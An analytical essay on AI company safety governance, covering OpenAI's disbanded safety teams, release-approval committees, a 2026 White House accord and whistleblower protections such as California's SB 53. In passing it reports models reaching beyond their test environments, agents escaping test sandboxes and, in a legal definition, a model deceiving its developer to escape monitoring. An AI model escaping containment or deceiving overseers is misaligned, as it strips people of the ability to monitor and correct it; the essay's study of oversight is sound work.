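OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the company pledged the team 20% of its computing power. The original promise was 20% of what OpenAI had secured by that date, spread over four years, so if the company's computing power increased tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests.

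The team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Having Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, as one of its heads did not save the team or guarantee it computing power.

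OpenAI closed two more teams over the next two years. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, received the title of "chief futurist" and has since left the company.

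These closures are limited evidence about release decisions, because Superalignment did long-term research and AGI Readiness gave advice, and neither team had the job of approving models. Staff can also continue the same work elsewhere in a company. But repeated closures make it risky for employees to build careers around finding problems, and each new team has to earn colleagues' trust again.

In July 2026, OpenAI changed who its remaining safety teams reported to. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Glaese was responsible for research as well as safety, so the head of safety systems now reported to someone who had to weigh safety against progress on new models.

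In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added the denial and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

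Senior staff lead the work on separate dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Whether someone has the time and authority to consider all the dangers together matters more than whether this still counts as a team. OpenAI says Jain does, but she also has to run the rest of safety. Scandinaro had led Preparedness for only about five months, which is little time to learn how a company makes decisions and then challenge them.

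### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's formal process depends less on these teams than on two committees. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group, which brings together experts from across the company. It also had the Preparedness team report regularly to the group. The other committee, the Safety and Security Committee, consists of directors, and its job, according to OpenAI (2025), is to oversee major model releases.

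The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether to release a new model. Staff test the model and write a report on its dangerous capabilities. The advisory group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without help. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the protections. The chief executive or a delegate then decides.

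| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | Chief executive or delegate | OpenAI Foundation's board |
| To whom does it report? | Chief executive or delegate | Full board |
| Who pays for the safety work? | Chief executive or delegate | Same budget |
| Can it stop a release? | No, it makes recommendations | The board can reverse a decision |
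| Can it reach the board alone? | The framework describes no such route | Yes, but company leaders brief it |

The advisory group does badly on all five questions. Its members serve one-year terms, so the chief executive can drop a persistent critic without dismissing anyone. The framework also lets leaders decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". Without this rule, a few members could block a release indefinitely by refusing to finish a review. A fairer rule might set a deadline for the group's advice and require the chief executive to wait for it.

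The process does make warnings harder to suppress, because OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasons. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive information. If OpenAI keeps that promise, an employee can find out whether the chief executive overruled a warning or never received it.

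The Safety and Security Committee has more independence. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, its chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony, and Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Kolter can probably follow a technical argument better than most directors. But the committee learns about safety tests from company leaders, who may leave out a doubt because they sincerely consider it settled. The committee can demand more information, but its members first have to know what to ask for.

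Leaders also have a large say over the rules themselves. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but its recommendation goes to the chief executive like any other. The framework allows OpenAI to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to admit this publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and conclude that the overall risk had not risen meaningfully. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the people under pressure from the competitor would decide whether it had met them. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* offers a little more protection because it requires the company to show material changes to the board committee and publish its reasons within 30 days.

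OpenAI's rules had their hardest test so far in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the framework. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI slowed the model down. Further tests confirmed the rating, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. OpenAI then released Astra with stronger safeguards.

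This is good evidence that the process can delay a valuable product. It is weaker evidence that the safety team is independent, because OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and the Hugging Face breach had just given the company a strong reason to avoid another failure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that accepts that much overhead is taking the danger seriously. But a company trying to weaken a rule would also rewrite it just as a product reached the rule's limit, so someone who does not depend on the product's success should review the changes.

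### The other companies' safety rules

Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so the answers for the other four apply to the versions they published in 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" joint authority over releases. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders, became the officer in October 2024. The officer had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy, and the board had to approve changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a stronger position than that of OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer shared in the decision instead of only advising on it, and because a co-founder with a large stake is hard to intimidate. But Kaplan is also one of the seven people who control the founders' votes. He might stop a release that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted,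 but he is poorly placed to question a belief all the founders share, such as that Anthropic has to stay at the front of the field.

Google DeepMind relied on internal councils. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, led one of them, the AGI Safety Council, and the unit's chief operating officer co-chaired another. Councils like these can bring a warning to senior people quickly, but their members also help run the organisation whose models they review. The framework described no way for them to appeal to Alphabet's directors.

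Meta's framework left release decisions to "senior-level decision-makers", and xAI's relied on "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers. Neither document described a safety body that could block a release Zuckerberg or Musk wanted. A named risk owner gives colleagues somebody to warn and investigators somebody to question later, but may not have the power to prevent the danger.

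Founder control does not fully explain the differences in safety teams' independence. OpenAI, where no founder has a majority of the votes, gives its chief executive the final say, much as a founder-controlled company would. Anthropic gives its safety officer more power, but that officer is a founder. Founder control matters at the board level, because the directors who could reverse a bad decision at Meta or SpaceX depend on the founder who made it.

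### Should safety staff work inside research teams?

Chen defended the July reorganisation by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Problems are often easier to fix during training than a week before the launch. Staff who work beside the researchers hear about odd results that nobody puts in a report, and they know which tests a model could pass without being safe. The Next Web points out in its article on the Preparedness team that a separate department can also become a place that files warnings without acting on them.

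Critics reply that safety staff inside a research department have less power to delay a product, because the manager who decides their promotions also wants the model to succeed. Boeing's certification staff, whom the company paid to check designs on the regulator's behalf, reported similar pressure.

Both sides can be right, because a safety team has to find a problem and then get someone to fix it. The chance of preventing harm is roughly

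chance of finding the problem in time × chance of getting it fixed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team inside the research department finds 80% of serious problems but gets only 40% of those fixed, while a separate team finds 40% and gets 80% of those fixed. Either team alone would get 32% of serious problems fixed. If the inside team found the problems and the separate team got them fixed, the company could fix 64% (0.8 × 0.8). But if the inside team passed on only half of what it found because its manager disliked delays, the figure would fall back to 32%. Having both teams therefore helps only if the inside team can report to the separate team without asking its manager.

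Most of the known failures at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach happened even though employees, an internal team and a monitoring tool had spotted problems. Moving safety staff closer to research would have done little about executives who put the schedule first. It might have helped the internal team's observation reach senior staff, if none of them ever heard of it. One incident can't settle the argument, but it suggests that OpenAI had a greater shortage of people who could stop a test than of people who could see the danger.

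### What banks learned about risk officers

Banking offers the best statistical evidence on whether strong internal oversight makes a difference. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the bank's best-paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The score also included the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

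Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had less "tail risk", which the study measured by how badly a bank's shares did on their worst days of the year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

If banks had appointed powerful risk officers only after getting into trouble, the officers would have appeared alongside high risk, hiding any benefit. Measuring the score first avoids part of that problem. The result could still arise because cautious banks both pay their risk officers well and avoid bad loans. In that case, a reckless bank would gain little from adopting the same structure.

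One part of the study, its choice of measures, applies to AI companies. It measured rank, pay and access to the board, which cover similar ground to the five questions above, and found that they were associated with less extreme risk. An AI company could publish the same facts about its head of safety. By these measures, an interim head who reports to a vice president of research appears to hold a weak position, however capable she is.

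Other differences make the comparison less reliable. Banks have decades of records on which loans fail, while AI companies are trying to judge dangers that may never have occurred before, so even a powerful safety officer may not know what to forbid. Bank regulators can order a bank to change course, which gives a risk officer an ally outside the company. Tail risk in the study meant losses to shareholders, but an AI company could do far more harm to outsiders than to its own share price, so a risk officer who served only shareholders would not be cautious enough. Finally, most large banks have professional CEOs, so the study gives little idea of how much a risk officer could do under a founder whom the board cannot dismiss.

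### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the signing followed incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments.

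According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of control. Its staff will monitor models during training and use, including for signs that a model is hacking other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the faults it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator will check the same things independently. An independent board committee will receive reports from all of them.

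If companies take the last of these promises literally, safety staff will gain a route to the directors that does not depend on the chief executive's summary. At OpenAI, company leaders brief the board committee on safety tests. Under the accord, the committee is supposed to hear from the people who run the controls and from the auditors.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The target for the board committees is softer because, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The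 Jerusalem Post, the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January to review compliance.

The companies keep most of the important choices. None of the four layers covers who appoints the internal team's head, how much computing power the team gets, or whether it can stop a release. A company that already has a safety team could meet the deadline by renaming it. After Rosendorff left, Theranos also had a laboratory director in name only. Each company picks and pays its own auditor, and as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

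Nobody can enforce the promises either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Koch and his co-authors object that under a voluntary system a company can share what it likes and hide the rest. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face announced it.

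That objection is strongest where a founder controls the board. An "independent" committee at Meta or SpaceX would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg or Musk could replace, so a critical audit might reach people with no power to act on it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the committee could in principle overrule the chief executive. Even at Meta and SpaceX, though, a written audit would create a record that the founder had received the warning, and regulators or courts could later demand to see that record.

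Without revealing any trade secrets, companies could make the accord much easier to judge by publishing three facts with their plans: who can dismiss the head of the internal team, whether the auditor sends its findings to the board before managers can edit them, and what happens to a release while a serious finding remains open.

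## Whistleblower protection: laws, company policies and their limits

Auditors and directors often depend on employees to tell them where to look. California now protects some AI employees who warn of a catastrophe, the European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI law, and members of Congress have proposed a broader federal law. These measures can deter a company from punishing an employee for a warning, but none of them requires a chief executive to act on it.

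Many of the proposals go back to June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In a passage quoted by the legal think tank LawAI, they argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to let staff discuss those risks openly. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for companies not to punish anyone who went public after the other routes had failed.

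### What California's law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Some duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, xAI and OpenAI were the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. That list has probably grown. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose revenue now counts towards the $500 million threshold.

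SB 53 gives its broadest protection to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team. The definition leaves out contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

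A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

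- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some serious dangers. An employee who is almost certain that a model will cause an accident killing 40 people does not meet the test, but one who sees a small chance of an accident killing 10,000 might, if a court considers the risk material. A model that harms hundreds of people separately over a year might not qualify, because the harm would not come from a single incident. A cyberattack directed by a person would not qualify either, however large it was.

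Employees who fall outside this protection can rely on Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to someone at the company who can investigate. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that this includes violations of SB 53. Because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, an engineer who sees her employer break its own published rules can report a violation of the law without having to predict a catastrophe.

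The wording of a company's safety framework affects what its employees can report. An employee can easily tell whether the company has broken a promise to stop training when a particular test fails, but she may have nothing to report if it promised only that senior people would consider the risks. A company that wants few legal complaints therefore has a reason to write a vague framework.

### Who hears the warning, and what happens after retaliation

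Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside safety organisations. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

Large developers must also let covered employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month on the investigation, and share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for a middle manager to keep a warning from senior leadership. But a company could still release a model between quarterly updates, before its directors hear about the objection.

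The quarterly report also goes to the founder if the founder is an officer or director, as Zuckerberg is at Meta. SB 53 makes an exception for an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. An employee who merely thinks the founder has made a dangerous mistake may not have accused anyone of wrongdoing, in which case the founder would still see the report. The report should not contain her name, but the company might work out who wrote it if only four people knew about the test result. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the author.

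An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. This is a considerable advantage for the employee, because companies usually have better access to evidence about why they dismissed someone. A court can also order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

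The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking some of SB 53's other rules. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Damages from a private lawsuit might deter a company more, but the employee has to be willing to sue.

From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, without naming anyone. Unlike disaster files, these summaries should eventually provide a count of warnings that includes those not followed by a disaster. The count will omit warnings that employees never sent, so a low number will be as hard to interpret as a low number of hotline reports.

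### European protection and the American proposal

The European Union's whistleblower directive, passed in 2019, protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, expected employees with contracts under EU law to have enforceable protection from August. They can report to the European AI Office through an online tool.

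The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders, board members and people who help someone make a report. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The signatories of the 2024 letter had asked for similar protection.

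To be protected, an employee in the EU still has to report a possible breach of the law. Failing to deal with a known danger may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The larger problem is that most of the leading companies' researchers work in California and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, both outside the EU. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger.

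OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. They promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers of their protections every year. Meta declined to sign, so it has to find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

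*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes US federal law as a patchwork that generally protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York is an exception because its law, as LawAI notes, can protect a warning about significant harm to a single person, so an engineer in New York may have better protection than a colleague at the same company in San Francisco.

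Senator Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring 50 casualties or a violation of the law. Federal employees have had protection under the same standard for decades. The House version, summarised in congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also covers independent contractors. A worker would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. A worker who won could get their job back and twice their lost pay, plus interest.

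The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, published in June, includes a section on retaliation. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Employees could therefore lose protection if Congress replaced California's rules with weaker ones, so the exact scope of the override matters as much as the new protections.

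### Contracts that silence people in advance

A ban on retaliation helps only after somebody has spoken, but an American securities regulation, Rule 21F-17, applies earlier. It bars anyone from impeding reports to the SEC of possible securities law violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalise a company for the agreement alone, even if the agreement has never stopped anyone from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues report that the agency brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

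The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in 2024 relied on this principle. According to ThePrint, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made employees give up their federal right to a whistleblower reward, and they asked the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement.

The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon has no securities complaint unless the company has also misled investors, for example by claiming to have run safety tests that it skipped. The judge who dismissed the WhatsApp security case against Meta similarly found that the employee's warnings did not fit the law the employee had used. Anthropic's staff can now compare what they see at work with the additional official statements in its prospectus, so reporting to the SEC may now be more useful to them.

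SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The proposed federal law would make such contracts unenforceable against whistleblowers, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because employees obey contracts they don't know are unenforceable. GAO, the research agency of the US Congress, likewise found that potential whistleblowers may not understand their protections and may stay silent for fear of the consequences. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to make the contracts themselves illegal, as Rule 21F-17 does.

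They also want the law to name the loss of shares as a form of retaliation. Employees of private AI companies often need the company's permission to sell, so a company can hurt a critic financially without dismissing or suing them. A court might decide that the proposed law already covers this, but an employee with $2 million in shares would have to risk that money before knowing how a court would rule.

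| | Who it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophe rule | Employees who handle serious safety risks | Danger of a listed catastrophe | Attorney General, federal authorities, some people inside the company | In force |
| California Labor Code | All employees | Suspected violation of the law | Government agencies, some people inside the company | In force |
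| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants and others | Suspected breach of EU law | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | Due to cover the AI Act from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and, in the House version, contractors | Substantial and specific danger, or violation | Government, people inside the company | Awaiting a vote in August 2026 |
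| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible violation of securities law | SEC | In force |

### Three employees under SB 53

SB 53's limits are easier to see if we imagine a large AI company in California with employees in positions similar to those of the Theranos, OceanGate and OpenAI employees described earlier.

An employee with Erika Cheung's job might find that an AI system that interprets blood tests fails a quarter of its quality checks, and report this to her manager, who ignores her, and then to a federal agency. Both are permitted recipients, but she may not be a covered employee because her job is to check accuracy. The danger also would not qualify, because wrong results would hurt patients one at a time and bad medical advice is not one of the three listed kinds of behaviour. She would need to rely on the general Labor Code instead and identify a law the company had broken. The real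 Cheung could probably have done that, because detailed federal rules govern blood-testing laboratories, but an employee whose product has few specific rules may have no law to cite.

An AI company's equivalent of David Lochridge would inspect the closed environment where it tests its agents. If he told his boss that the agents could get out and the company dismissed him within days, he would almost certainly count as a covered employee, and his boss as a permitted recipient of the report. The law would protect him if he reasonably believed the agents could escape and cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the timing of his dismissal would help him show that the report contributed to it. The law would not protect him if he feared an accident that would kill five people, the number who died on the Titan, even if he were certain it would happen.

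If a company dismisses a researcher for sharing a worry about a model with an outside safety organisation, SB 53 does not protect that conversation, because the organisation is not a permitted recipient. This is so even though she probably counts as a covered employee and her concern may be about a real catastrophe. She would have a better case if she had first raised the same concern with her manager. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the outside contact even if she had never complained internally. Clear written rules about outside contact would make this easier for the company to prove. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI say OpenAI was still developing such rules.

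| | Quality checker | Inspector | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee? | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Danger large enough and of a listed kind? | No | Depends on what the agents can do | Depends on the warning |
| Permitted recipient? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection under SB 53's catastrophe rule? | No | If the danger qualifies | No |
| Protection under the proposed federal law? | Probably | Probably | Probably not |

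The federal proposal would help the quality checker and the inspector because it has no casualty threshold. It would do little for the researcher, since it protects only reports to the government or inside the company. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a company can also cut off access for outside testers who find something inconvenient. Neither SB 53 nor the federal proposal protects testers whom the company does not pay.

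### Company policies

A company can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's January 2026 policy applies to contractors and interns as well as employees, and covers any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The quality checker in the example would easily meet that standard. OpenAI also allows employees to report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first.

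OpenAI's Compliance team runs an anonymous reporting line and receives safety concerns that employees do not want to raise through normal discussion. The team consults experts and can refer a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It can also conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision. OpenAI's policy does not give employees a right to have directors hear a concern, so company staff decide whether it goes past the chief executive to the board. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors partly close this gap for covered employees who report a catastrophic danger.

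The review's stated goal is to determine whether "the right decision makers" have made the decision with enough information. If Compliance does its job well, it should catch a manager who suppresses an objection by hiding a test result, but it has no mandate to reverse an informed decision by Altman to overrule the objection and accept the risk.

OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two working days and give an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and does not treat their review as a formal investigation. Some informality is reasonable, because experts can disagree about a model's dangers without anyone having done anything wrong. But a deadline matters more to an employee worried about a launch next week than to one reporting a false expense claim.

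The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. Outside the EU, it does not protect employees who take a concern to the press or an independent safety organisation. An employee who works with outside evaluators therefore needs to know which disclosures the company has authorised.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the responsible scaling officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan. Anthropic promised staff a way to take complaints about the officer's own conduct to at least one director. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, which addressed one of the demands in the 2024 letter. A founder has the authority to act quickly on a complaint, but may find it hard to judge a complaint that Anthropic's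 whole strategy is reckless.

Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that prohibit retaliation and list people and hotlines to contact. xAI's August 2025 risk framework refers to employees' right to tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. At Meta and xAI, anyone who receives an internal report ultimately answers to Zuckerberg or Musk.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued in June 2026, claiming that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns. His allegation is unproven. A judge is one of the few people who can review such a dismissal without depending on Musk.

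Employees also need to know and trust these policies. At Boeing, nearly all the certification staff knew how to report undue pressure, but many still felt it. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or in writing every year. A survey of AI employees should therefore ask whether they have withheld a concern in the past year, whether they believe the anonymous line is anonymous, and what happened to the last colleague who used it, as well as whether they have read the notice.

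### Whether protection and rewards work

Research suggests that employees are an important source of information about corporate fraud but often suffer for providing it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, more than the SEC or auditors did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

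In a study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The study attributes much of the difference to the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf when it has been defrauded and keep part of the money recovered. The government pays for a lot of healthcare, so the law covers many frauds in the industry. Healthcare fraud may also be easier for employees to spot, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

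Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, provide better causal evidence by using court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations, and a larger share of cases that the government joined or settled. If the money had mainly attracted people with baseless complaints, the share of successful cases should have fallen.

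Rewards would be harder to use for AI safety than for fraud, because a warning that prevents a disaster doesn't recover stolen money that could fund them. Lawmakers could pay whistleblowers from fines, but under SB 53 these might be too small. Even at 30%, the top rate under the False Claims Act, the maximum $1 million fine for breaking a safety framework would yield $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo put at risk. A reward might also tempt an employee to go to a regulator before giving managers a chance to fix the problem, unless the law paid people who had first reported it internally.

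These studies also measure whether misconduct comes to light, not whether companies heed safety objections. Rewarding whistleblowers could make a founder more careful to obey the law without making the founder more willing to delay a dangerous product that is legal.

### Trade secrets and security

AI companies have good reasons to control what employees disclose. A description of how an agent escaped from a test environment could help someone repeat the attack, and a leaked safety report might reveal how to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon. Disclosures could also show competitors how a company trains its models. An employee who copies thousands of files to prove one point may do more harm than the danger she wanted to report, and managers cannot always tell a whistleblower from someone taking valuable documents to a rival.

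The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that people reporting risks should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. SB 53 makes a similar compromise. It exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing the reports to other parts of government. Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016, a year after Theranos sent Cheung its letter about trade secrets. The Act addresses part of the problem by giving people immunity if they confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

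These arguments justify limits on public disclosure, but they are weaker grounds for stopping an employee from telling a regulator that can keep the information secret. That regulator needs secure systems and enough expertise to understand the report. LawAI warns that California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, need specialist help to evaluate AI risks. An employee might reasonably hesitate to send details of a dangerous model to an office that could not assess them or keep them secure.

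### Which kinds of suppression the law can reach

Whistleblower laws work best when the suppression of an objection leaves a record. A regulator can read a contract that forbids disclosure, and a court can compare the date of a complaint with the date of a dismissal. It is harder to prove that a manager gave an employee dull assignments because she raised a warning, or that colleagues stopped inviting her to meetings. Employees can also be reluctant to object because they admire the founder or feel loyal to them, which no court could prohibit.

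Whistleblower law does little to address suppression that happens before an employee knows about a danger, such as the limits on research that two former Meta employees described to the Senate. Without the research, employees may lack the information to form a reasonable belief. To address this, lawmakers would need to require companies to run particular tests and keep the results.

SB 53's quarterly reports to directors can expose a manager who filters warnings before passing them up. The reports are most useful where the directors can overrule the chief executive, as at Anthropic, and least useful where the founder chooses the directors. A report to the Attorney General bypasses the founder, but LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law.

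A company can also reject a warning without punishing the person who gave it. There is no public report that OpenAI retaliated against the two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. If it did not retaliate, a stronger law against retaliation would have changed nothing for them.
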